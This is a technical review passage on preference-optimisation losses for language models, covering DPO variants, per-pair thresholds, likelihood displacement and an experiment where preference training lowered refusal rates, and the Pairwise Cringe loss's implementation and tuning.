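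Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the hinge, though it is weaker than their experimental evidence. They prove that, on a bounded interval, a hinge with its corner at zero is the closest convex function lying below the 0-1 loss, which counts misordered pairs. However, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a standard result that a convex loss must be differentiable at zero, with a negative slope there, to recover the right order from noisy labels. A hinge with its corner at zero fails this condition. If 80% of judges prefer one response, its average loss is lowest when the model is indifferent between the two. The loss that Wu and colleagues recommend avoids this problem because its positive threshold moves the corner away from zero, but their theorem doesn't cover that loss.

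### Thresholds that differ from pair to pair

DPO's threshold varies between pairs only because the reference model's margins do. Some methods deliberately set a threshold or target for each pair, based on ratings of the responses or on how well the model is doing. The Pairwise Cringe gate could likewise use a separate $b$ for each pair.

Margin matching preference optimisation (MMPO), from Kim and colleagues, uses ratings. If $q$ is the gap between the two responses' ratings, the target probability of preference is $p = \sigma(\eta q)$, where $\eta$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and DPO's prediction:

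$$\mathcal{L}_{MMPO} = -p \log \sigma(z) - (1 - p)\log \sigma(-z), \qquad z = \beta(M - M_{ref})$$

Its weight is $\beta(p - \sigma(z))$. The weight reaches zero when the margin has grown by $\eta q / \beta$ and turns negative after that, so each pair's stopping point is proportional to its rating gap $q$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 gives a target $p$ of 0.62 and a stopping point of 5, while a gap of 6 gives 0.95 and 30. The pair with the smaller gap also starts with about a quarter of the other pair's weight.

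Kim and colleagues found the largest benefit on noisy human data. Google's Gemma 7B scored 7.23 on MT-Bench after they trained it with their method on Reddit replies with ratings derived from votes. With DPO on the same data it scored 6.49, below its 6.84 before preference training. With GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback the difference was smaller, 7.53 against 7.40, and for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma it was only 0.01. IPO, which also has a finite stopping point but uses the same one for every pair, scored 6.50 with the larger model on UltraFeedback, so adapting the target to the pair may be what helps. That is one result for one model, though, and IPO may have needed different settings.

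*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) also uses the size of the quality gap, but it subtracts an offset inside DPO's sigmoid. With an offset $\delta$, the weight is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta(M_{ref} - M) + \delta)$, which moves the threshold from $M_{ref}$ to $M_{ref} + \delta/\beta$. At the start of training, an offset of 2 raises the sigmoid's value from 0.5 to 0.881. A positive offset gives clear preferences more weight than DPO does, whereas MMPO's soft target gives doubtful ones less. As in DPO, the weight shrinks as $M$ grows but never reaches zero.

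Adaptive margin-attached preference optimisation (AMaPO) needs no ratings. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, start from the problem in the example of two pairs at −30 and +30. DPO's threshold can be so high that it overtrains pairs the model already orders correctly, or so low that it undertrains misordered ones. SimPO's fixed positive target avoids the second fault but still pushes on correctly ordered pairs that fall short of it. AMaPO replaces the fixed target with one that depends on the other pairs in the same training batch. Let $r = \beta\bar{M}$ be the pair's scaled margin, and let $\mu$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of $r$ over the batch:

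$$u = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - r}{s}\cdot\mu\right), \qquad h = \begin{cases} \beta e^{u} & \text{if } u > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } u = 0 \end{cases}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{AMaPO} = -\log \sigma(r - h)$$

The loss applies a stop-gradient to the target $h$. When the batch mean is positive, pairs below the mean get a target that grows quickly with their distance from it, and pairs above the mean get no target.

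The exponential makes this change abrupt at the mean, where $h$ jumps from 0 just above it to about $\beta$ just below it. With $\beta = 3$, about the best value in Deng and colleagues' tests, a batch mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the sigmoid that scales the gradient is 0.905 for a pair at 0.9 and 0.250 for a pair at 1.1. AMaPO thus behaves rather like a hard gate at the batch mean, except that the gradient above the mean shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero. The formula also assumes that the mean is positive. If it is negative, as it could be early in training, the two minus signs cancel for pairs above the mean, so the better-ordered pairs get the extra push.

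Deng and colleagues found that AMaPO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their settings, by 1.4 to 4.4 points after correction for length. They also measured how often the models gave the better response the higher probability on RM-Bench, whose response pairs vary in style. For the base version of Llama3-8B, accuracy was 58.6% with AMaPO, 56.9% with SimPO and 54.6% with DPO. When the better response had the worse style, accuracy was 25.4% with AMaPO and 15.0% with DPO. Guessing would give 50%, so the models still favoured style, although reallocating weight between pairs helped.

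Deng and colleagues also removed the rule that gives well-ordered pairs a target of zero, which is the part of AMaPO closest to Xu and colleagues' reason for using a gate. Without the rule, the base model's win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3%. The instruction-tuned version's win rate rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, the best result in that test, but its MT-Bench score dropped from 7.2 to 6.7. Whether a loss should give a target of zero to pairs that are already in order may therefore depend on how much training the model has had.

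## Why can a pairwise loss make the preferred response less likely?

The margin between the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities can grow while both log-probabilities fall. Suppose a model starts with log-probabilities of −100 for the preferred response and −110 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −120 and −160. The margin rises from 10 to 40. If the starting model is the reference and $\beta$ is 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair drops from 0.693 to 0.049, even though the model has become almost 500 million times less likely to write the preferred response.

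The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so when the preferred and dispreferred responses both become less likely, other responses gain the probability they lose. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to paraphrases of the preferred response, but they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse responses. The effect is well known, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it.

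A developer may welcome a fall in the preferred response's probability when both responses are bad, such as two pieces of dangerous advice about the smoke alarm. The fall is a problem when the model should produce the preferred response, such as a correct solution to a maths problem or an answer from a stronger model.

### How one response's gradient moves the other

Both responses depend on the same weights, so a training step that acts on one also moves the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement and work out its size. Let $u$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $v$ that of the rejected response's. DPO's gradient is $-w(u - v)$, where $w$ is $\beta$ times its sigmoid, so a step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta w(u - v)$. For a small step, each log-probability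 changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta \log p(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta w\big(\|u\|^2 - u \cdot v\big), \qquad \Delta \log p(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta w\big(u \cdot v - \|v\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $u \cdot v$ is positive when changing the weights to make one response more likely also tends to make the other more likely. Subtracting the change in the rejected response's log-probability from the change in the preferred response's gives $\eta w\|u - v\|^2$, which is never negative. A small step therefore never narrows the margin, but the loss does not determine whether each response becomes more or less likely.

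Both responses become less likely when

$$\|u\|^2 < u \cdot v < \|v\|^2$$

An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the first inequality implies the second. Dividing the first inequality by that product shows that the cosine of the angle between the gradients must exceed $\|u\|/\|v\|$. The two gradients therefore have to point in similar directions, and the rejected response's gradient has to be longer. The table gives three examples, with changes in units of $\eta w$.

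| Length of $u$ | Length of $v$ | Cosine | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.40 | +0.8 | −12.8 | +13.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | −2 | −10 | +8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | +10 | +2 | +8 |

In the last example, both responses become more likely, which is dangerous if training is meant to stop the model from writing the rejected one. The loss is the same as in the example above it, because the margin grows by the same amount.

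Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the larger gradient. One likely reason is that a token's gradient shrinks as the model predicts the token better. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before preference training, which improves its predictions of those responses. This step may therefore make the probability of the preferred responses more likely to fall during preference training.

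### Why similar responses are at risk

Suppose two responses differ by a single word in the middle. The shared opening cancels out of the margin's gradient, as it does in Pairwise Cringe. At the differing word, the loss raises the preferred token's probability and lowers the other's, as intended. The preferred response can still become less likely because of the identical words that follow.

Yuan and colleagues studied pairs such as "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". The push on a token's logit has size $1 - p$, so if the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the loss pushes its logit up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.2 in the second. A model that processes the two contexts similarly will apply both pushes to nearly the same weights, and the net effect is to lower the logit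 of "sentiment". Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the model predicts the shared words at least as well in the preferred response. Each additional shared word then lowers the preferred response's probability further.

The idea was tested by training GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were single words, the correct label became more likely. When both responses had the same ending after the label, the preferred response became less likely, and it fell further with the longer ending. The cosine between the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses was negative for single words and positive with a shared ending, and it rose with the ending's length. Within one pair, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some words that appeared in both responses were almost parallel.

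These results support the link between shared words and falling probability, but they don't confirm the exact condition. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the responses with shared endings always satisfied the inequality that should guarantee a rise, yet the preferred responses still became less likely. They suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent on one pair, whereas developers usually train on large batches with an optimiser that rescales each step.

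In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a pair made the preferred response more likely, along with a reworded version that the model had never trained on. The likelihood of unrelated responses barely changed. If training on one response also shifts the likelihood of similar ones in the same direction, making a rejected response less likely will also lower the likelihood of a preferred response that resembles it.

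### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

Razin and colleagues found that the preferred response could become less likely even when each response was a single token and the model trained on a single prompt. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then applied DPO to one prompt, repeating this with ten prompts. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

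The reversal was brief. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept for this analysis. By step 25 it had left the top three, and most of the probability had gone to "no" and "No" with a leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens. With the larger Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when the rejected answer was "No", but other spellings of "yes" took its place.

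Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO raises the probability of a preferred single token, but their proof holds the model's hidden vector fixed. This vector is the model's internal summary of the text so far, and a token's logit is the inner product of the hidden vector and a vector belonging to that token. Razin and colleagues also prove that the preferred token's probability can't fall if the hidden vector stays fixed. It can fall in ordinary training because the hidden vector moves. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

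An invented example with two dimensions shows how "Yes" can gain. The first number measures how negative a word is and the second how plain it is, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, −1) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by 0, −5 and +4. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 5, but the subtraction removes what the two negative answers have in common, and "Yes" gains most. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar result for whole responses, in which where the lost probability goes depends on how likely the other responses already were and how similar their gradients are.

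For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the danger with a score they call CHES, for centred hidden embedding similarity. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors across the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, $u \cdot v - \|u\|^2 > 0$, but uses hidden vectors instead of gradients. It takes much less compute because it needs only one pass through the data and no training.

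To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it and trained a separate model on each of five groups of 512 pairs, taken from different points in the ranking. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer. Preferred responses tend to be longer in AlpacaFarm, so Xu and colleagues' pairs may be less likely to cause a fall on average.

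### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The most worrying result comes from Razin and colleagues' experiment on safety training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a general reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on 85% of its pairs.

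DPO made Gemma and Llama less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because the training data rewarded only refusal and the choice between similar responses.

Those choices between similar responses appear to be the cause. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO made one refusal less likely because another was preferred, much as it made "Never" less likely in favour of "No". Refusal rates also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers. Training on just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Less training alone would have left the rate unchanged, so the small amount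 of data doesn't explain the increase. When the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs, the refusal rate fell again.

The setup was unusually risky because it ranked one refusal against another, which a careful developer would hesitate to do. However, a developer who generates pairs from a model that is already fairly safe will get many pairs of refusals unintentionally. Razin and colleagues note that DPO's success at general instruction following suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

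Researchers have since proposed changes to the loss itself. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply, and adds a term that, under DPO, keeps the preferred response about as likely as before. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* derives versions of DPO from measures of drift other than the KL divergence. *LeanPO* (2025) addresses models that take video as input and argues that repetition between frames makes the problem worse for them.

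Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its length before subtracting. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes in proportion to $\|u\|(1 - \cos\theta)$, and that of the rejected response in proportion to $-\|v\|(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. A small step therefore cannot make the preferred response less likely or the rejected one more likely.

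### Adding cross-entropy on the preferred response

A simpler remedy is to train the model to imitate the preferred response at the same time. Adding $-\lambda \log p(y_w \mid x)$ to the DPO loss changes the first of Yuan and colleagues' formulas to

$$\Delta \log p(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\big[(w + \lambda)\|u\|^2 - w\,u \cdot v\big]$$

The preferred response now becomes more likely whenever $u \cdot v < (1 + \lambda/w)\|u\|^2$. The extra term also adds $\eta\lambda\,u \cdot v$ to the change in the rejected response's log-probability, which pushes it up when the gradients point in similar directions.

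Yuan and colleagues compared several losses while training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts. With DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses tended to fall together. The preferred response consistently became more likely with SLiC-HF and other losses that include cross-entropy on that response.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the cross-entropy term can also improve results. The method starts with Llama-2-70B-Chat and the roughly 7,500 math problems in GSM8K's training set. The model writes 30 solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Solutions with the right answer become preferred responses and the rest become rejected ones, with ten pairs per problem. Training uses DPO plus cross-entropy on the preferred solution, averaged over its length. The trained model then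 writes new solutions for the next iteration.

Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one iteration, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Doubling the data in the first iteration raised accuracy to only 74.8%, so new solutions from the improved model helped more than extra solutions from the old one.

To measure the effect of the cross-entropy term, Pang and colleagues repeated the first iteration without it. They did the same on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

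| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO plus cross-entropy | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The term raised accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, but only 2.0 on ARC-Challenge. Fine-tuning on the same solutions before DPO was no substitute for the term, and on the two mathematics tasks DPO reached lower accuracy from the fine-tuned model than from the original one. On GSM8K, fine-tuning first also made the likelihood of the preferred solutions fall further during DPO, as one would expect if fine-tuning makes their gradients smaller.

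The falling probability of preferred solutions explains only part of these gains. On GSM8K, DPO made the preferred solutions less likely, and the extra term made them more likely. On MATH and ARC-Challenge, DPO left their probability roughly unchanged, yet the term still improved accuracy. Imitating correct solutions is useful in itself, as the second row of the table shows. The rejected solutions also matter, because fine-tuning alone raised their log-probabilities almost as high as those of the preferred ones.

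Pang and colleagues doubt that the cross-entropy term is always necessary. The model they trained had generated the responses itself, so it already gave them fairly high probability, and they say it is unclear whether the term would help with responses from other models. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the drop in refusals, but removing pairs with similar responses raised refusal rates more.

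### How well is Pairwise Cringe protected?

Pairwise Cringe includes a cross-entropy term on the preferred response, but the gate multiplies that term, so its weight shrinks as the margin grows. The model can still lower the loss by widening the margin. Pang and colleagues add their cross-entropy term outside the DPO loss, so its weight stays constant as the DPO gradient shrinks.

The earlier formulas show how much this matters. Leaving aside the small Cringe term, cross-entropy has weight $g$ and the margin route has weight $c = g(1-g)\mathcal{L}_{Bin}/\tau$, so the preferred response rises when

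$$u \cdot v < \left(1 + \frac{g}{c}\right)\|u\|^2, \qquad \frac{g}{c} = \frac{\tau}{(1-g)\,\mathcal{L}_{Bin}}$$

The ratio $g/c$ has the same role as $\lambda/w$ in Pang and colleagues' loss, and a higher ratio means better protection. The table compares the two ratios. For DPO, it uses Pang and colleagues' settings ($\beta$ of 0.1 and cross-entropy weight of 1) and a preferred response of 100 tokens. For Pairwise Cringe, it uses summed log-probabilities, a $\tau$ of 10 and an $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ of 120.

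| Value of the sigmoid or gate | DPO plus cross-entropy: $\lambda/w$ | Pairwise Cringe: $g/c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.953 | 0.10 | 1.76 |
| 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.119 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 0.018 | 5.56 | 0.08 |

As the model learns to order a pair correctly, Pang and colleagues' loss gives the preferred response more protection, while Pairwise Cringe gives it less. For the pair in the first table whose responses both became less likely, with gradients of length 2 and 4 and a cosine of 0.75, the preferred response becomes more likely only if the ratio exceeds 0.5. Under Pang and colleagues' loss, this happens once DPO's sigmoid drops below 0.2, and the protection keeps improving as the sigmoid falls further. Under Pairwise Cringe, it happens only while the gate is above 0.83, so the loss protects the preferred response only in pairs that the model has badly misordered.

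Averaging the log-probabilities, as Xu and colleagues do in their published code, reduces $\mathcal{L}_{Bin}$ from 120 to about 1.2 when each response has 100 tokens. With $b = -10$ and $\tau = 10$, the gate is about 0.27 when the responses are equally likely, and the ratio is 11.4. The preferred response could then become less likely only if the rejected response's gradient were more than twelve times as long as the preferred response's. Xu and colleagues lowered $\tau$ to 1 for their second iteration, which reduces the ratio to about 0.83 and makes the protection against such a fall much weaker.

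The pair that moved from −100 and −110 to −120 and −160 shows the same contrast. Suppose $b$ is −10 and $\tau$ is 10, and again ignore the Cringe term. With summed log-probabilities, the Pairwise Cringe loss on this pair falls from 11.9 to 0.8, so training would encourage the change. With log-probabilities averaged over 100 tokens, the loss rises from 0.27 to 0.31, so training would discourage it. With averages and a $\tau$ of 1, the loss falls by about 11%.

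These calculations ignore the influence of other pairs in the data. Xu and colleagues report no log-probability curves for the preferred and rejected responses, so their experiments don't test the protection. They left out a KL penalty because they saw no degradation without one. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can perform well overall while its preferred responses become less likely. Recording the two log-probabilities separately during both iterations would show whether this happened, and the training code already computes them to obtain the margin.

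## How is the loss implemented and tuned?

Pairwise Cringe adds about twenty lines of code to an ordinary fine-tuning loop. The easiest mistakes involve which tokens to count and whether to sum or average their log-probabilities. The equations in the paper by Xu and colleagues differ from its printed code on the second point.

### One training step

The pseudocode below follows the equations for one pair, using summed log-probabilities. A real implementation processes many pairs in parallel and averages their losses.

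```
scores_w = model(prompt + preferred)    # scores_w[t]: logits for response token t
scores_l = model(prompt + rejected)     # a separate forward pass

# every sum below skips prompt tokens and padding
logp_w = sum over t of log_softmax(scores_w[t])[preferred[t]]
logp_l = sum over t of log_softmax(scores_l[t])[rejected[t]]

cringe = 0
for each token t of the rejected response:
    bad = scores_l[t][rejected[t]]
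    top = the 5 highest logits in scores_l[t], leaving out the rejected token
    alt = one entry of top, drawn with probabilities softmax(top)
    cringe = cringe + log(1 + exp(bad - alt))

margin = logp_w - logp_l
gate = sigmoid((b - margin) / tau)
loss = gate * (-logp_w + alpha * cringe)
```

A language model's logits at each position score the next token, so the code has to shift them by one place to line them up with the response. The mask should keep each response's end token, or the model won't learn where to stop.

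Xu and colleagues' cross-entropy formula includes the prompt's tokens as well as the response's, though they say that training on the response alone is an option. The choice matters more here than in ordinary fine-tuning because the binary loss multiplies the gradient through the margin. At $\tau = 10$, a long prompt that adds 200 to a binary loss of 120 raises the peak coefficient on that gradient from 3 to 8, even though both responses share the prompt.

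Gradients flow through both log-probabilities, the logit of each rejected token and the logit of its sampled alternative. The random draw passes no gradient and only determines which logit the loss raises. In PyTorch, calling `detach` on the gate gives the stop-gradient version of the loss.

The gate depends on both log-probabilities, so the code normally keeps the intermediate results of both forward passes in memory until it computes the gradient. Binary Cringe can process the two responses separately, even in different batches.

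### Memory and compute compared with DPO

DPO also needs each response's log-probability under the reference model. By a common rule of thumb, computing gradients takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. By that estimate, Pairwise Cringe takes as much compute as six forward passes per pair, and DPO takes as much as eight, or a third more.

The difference in memory is smaller. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB, not counting intermediate results. A frozen reference copy at 2 bytes per weight adds 14 GB.

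A developer can avoid most of this overhead. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents an option that computes all the reference log-probabilities before training, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. Training then needs only two stored numbers per pair, regardless of the number of epochs. The option doesn't work with streamed datasets or with methods that update the reference model during training. For an ordinary fixed dataset, though, dropping the reference model is more a convenience than a large saving.

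### Checking the published listing

The token-level part of Xu and colleagues' code matches the equations. It takes the tokens with the $k + 1$ highest logits, removes the rejected token, or the lowest-scoring token if the rejected one isn't among them, and samples from the rest. However, the listing defines this function under one name and calls it under another, so it can't run as printed. It also defaults to $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, while the experiments used $k = 5$ and $\alpha$ of at most 0.01, so copying the defaults would give the Cringe term at least a hundred times its tested weight.

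More seriously, the pairwise listing uses a single set of logits for both responses. Suppose the preferred answer about the smoke alarm begins "Replace the battery" and the rejected one "Take out the battery". To score the third word of the rejected answer, the code needs the model's prediction after "Take out". If the logits came from the preferred answer, it would get the prediction after "Replace the" instead. Both the log-probability of the rejected response and its Cringe loss would be wrong from the first difference onwards.

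The listing also mixes up pairs within a batch. It stores one gate per pair as a column, but flattens the token losses of all pairs into one long row. PyTorch expands the column and the row into a grid, so each gate multiplies the losses of every pair. After averaging, the token losses of every pair are weighted by the batch's average gate. In a batch of two pairs with gates of 0.95 and 0.05, both get a weight of 0.5. Reshaping the losses to one row per pair fixes this. A test can catch the error by checking that the loss on a batch equals the average of the losses on its pairs computed one at a time.

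These faults may not have affected the experiments. The listing can't run as printed, so it is probably a tidied version of the real training code. The equations are a safer guide for a new implementation.

### Did the experiments use sums or averages?

The paper defines the margin as a difference between summed log-probabilities, but the listing divides each sum by the number of tokens. Suppose two 200-token responses have summed log-probabilities of −240 and −200. The summed margin is −40, while the averages of −1.2 and −1.0 give a margin of −0.2. The table shows the gate for this pair and two others of the same length, with $b = -10$.

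| Margin, summed | Margin, averaged | Gate on sums, $\tau = 10$ | Gate on averages, $\tau = 10$ | Gate on sums, $\tau = 1$ | Gate on averages, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −0.2 | 0.953 | 0.273 | 1.00000 | 0.00006 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| +20 | +0.1 | 0.047 | 0.267 | 0.00000 | 0.00004 |

With sums, the gate separates these pairs sharply. With averages and a $\tau$ of 10, it gives them nearly equal weight.

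The experiments probably used summed log-probabilities rather than averages. In the first iteration, Xu and colleagues ran the hard gate with $b = -10$, so only pairs with a margin of −10 or lower trained the model. If the margin used averages, a pair would qualify only if the rejected response's tokens were, by geometric mean, at least about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred response's. Almost no pair would qualify, and the model would have stayed close to its fine-tuned starting point. But the run beat supervised fine-tuning by about 11 points. With sums, many pairs would qualify, since Chen and colleagues found that preference-tuned models misordered about 60% of AlpacaFarm's validation pairs by summed log-probability.

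The results with the soft gate support the same conclusion. If the margin were computed on averages with $\tau = 10$, the gate would be close to 0.27 for every pair, and the gradient through the margin would be only about 9% as strong as the cross-entropy gradient. Pairwise Cringe would then have been almost the same as Binary Cringe, yet it outperformed Binary Cringe by about six points in the first iteration. The two runs also used different values of $\alpha$, so this comparison is less controlled.

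An error in the reported settings could undermine the inference. If the hard gate's threshold had been +10 in the first iteration, as it was in the second, a gate on averages would have let every pair through, making it equivalent to Binary Cringe. The scores don't rule this out, since the hard gate scored only about two points higher than Binary Cringe in both iterations.

If the runs used sums, the gradient through the margin played a large role in training, and the loss did much less than the listing implies to keep the preferred response from becoming less likely. Dividing the binary loss by length as well would not change this, because it scales both parts of a pair's gradient equally.

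A developer who uses averages, perhaps to stop response length from affecting the gate, should also rescale $b$ and $\tau$. For 200-token responses, dividing both by 200 gives −0.05 and 0.05, which reproduces the gate of 0.953 for the first pair in the table. Xu and colleagues report no runs with settings like these.

### Settings and cost

Xu and colleagues sampled alternatives from the top five tokens in every Cringe run. The other settings varied:

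| Loss and data | Iteration | $\alpha$ | $b$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Cringe, human preferences | 1 | 0.005 | – | – |
| Binary Cringe, human preferences | 2 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Hard gate, human preferences | 1 | 0.005 | −10 | – |
| Hard gate, human preferences | 2 | 0.01 | +10 | – |
| Pairwise Cringe, human preferences | 1 | 0.01 | −10 | 10 |
| Pairwise Cringe, human preferences | 2 | 0.005 | −10 | 1 |
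| Pairwise Cringe, simulated preferences | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 10 |
| Pairwise Cringe, simulated preferences | 2 | 0.01 | −10 | 1 |

In the experiments, $\tau$ had to be of the right magnitude, between 1 and 10, while $b$ mattered less. Setting $b$ to 0 instead of −10 lowered the win rate by about one point in the first iteration. In the second iteration, the soft and hard gates had thresholds 20 apart, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the gate's shape.

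These values suit one model and one dataset. With other data, a sensible first step is to compute the margins of the training pairs under the starting model. The gate closes most of the way over a range of $6\tau$, so setting $\tau$ to about a sixth of the margins' spread lets the gate distinguish most pairs.

Xu and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95. They trained for up to 1,000 updates with batches of up to 512, on at most sixteen 80 GB A100 GPUs. Fine-tuning typically took under three hours, or less than 48 GPU-hours. They don't report a learning rate, so another team would have to find one. That team also couldn't rely on the limits on updates and batch size as settings, because a run that reached both would go through AlpacaFarm's 10,000 human-labelled pairs about 51 times.

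The second iteration also requires new data. The model writes four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model scores all 80,000. The code pairs the best and worst responses to each prompt and discards the other two. Iterative DPO requires the same generation and scoring, so this extra work isn't specific to the loss.

### What AdamW hides

With averages and a $\tau$ of 1, a gate of 0.00006 looks as if it should stop training altogether. AdamW prevents most of that. Ignoring weight decay, it changes each weight by

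$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $\hat{v}$ is a running average of the squared gradient. If every gate is 0.27, both $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ are 0.27 times as large as they would be without the gate, and the step hardly changes.

The constant $\epsilon$, set to $10^{-8}$ in these experiments, limits this effect. If the full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model has length 1, a typical weight's gradient is about $10^{-5}$. A gate of 0.00006 would reduce it to less than $10^{-9}$, well below $\epsilon$, and shrink the step to roughly 6% of its normal size. A gate of 0.27 would leave the gradient far above $\epsilon$.

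AdamW doesn't remove differences between pairs. Suppose two pairs pull a parameter in opposite directions with equal force before gating. If both gates are 0.27, the pulls cancel, just as they would without a gate. If the gates are 0.9 and 0.1, the first pair's pull is stronger, and AdamW can turn the difference into a nearly full-sized step. Even tiny gates can therefore affect the update. With averages and a $\tau$ of 1, a pair with a margin of −1 has about seven times the weight of a pair with a margin of +1, although both gates are close to zero.

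AdamW's rescaling also affects how much training slows as gates close. With a decay rate of 0.95, the running average of squared gradients mostly reflects the last 20 or so updates. If the gradients shrink gradually, AdamW soon scales the updates back up, and the model keeps changing at almost full speed on whatever gradient remains. With Hugging Face's default of 0.999, the average covers about 1,000 updates, as many as in Xu and colleagues' longest runs, so the same closing gates would slow training much more. A developer using 0.95 can't rely on the gate to end training and needs a falling learning rate or a stopping rule.

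A uniformly small gate also matters when the training objective has other terms. Xu and colleagues suggest training on binary feedback and pairs together, using both versions of Cringe. If the gate is about 0.27 for every pair, the pairs get roughly a quarter of the weight the developer intended, and AdamW can't correct this because it rescales only the combined gradient.

### What open libraries offer

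Developers who want to use Pairwise Cringe will probably have to implement it themselves. *DPO Trainer* is part of the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for language model post-training. In August 2026 it listed fifteen loss types, including DPO, a hinge loss, IPO and a paired version of BCO. Developers can combine these losses with chosen weights, so DPO plus cross-entropy on the preferred response requires no new code.

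Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which matches TRL's methods to their papers, adds KTO and BCO for binary feedback, and SimPO and several other losses for pairs. KTO has a trainer in the main library, while SimPO and the unpaired version of BCO are in an experimental section. Neither page lists Binary or Pairwise Cringe. EasyDeL, another open-source training library, offers many of the same losses as TRL for DPO-style training.

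The closest substitute in TRL is probably SimPO with a cross-entropy term on the preferred response, which TRL's experimental trainer supports. This combination uses a sigmoid with a fixed threshold and no reference model, but the sigmoid doesn't scale the cross-entropy, and no term contrasts individual tokens in the rejected response.

TRL's loss-type names can mislead anyone comparing objectives. One documentation page attributes the `sigmoid_norm` option to SimPO, but the formula in the index divides DPO's log-ratios by length and keeps the reference model. One page describes the paired version of BCO as a classifier that labels preferred responses 1 and rejected responses 0, but the index gives a formula identical to DPO's. It is worth reading the code before attributing a result to SimPO or BCO.

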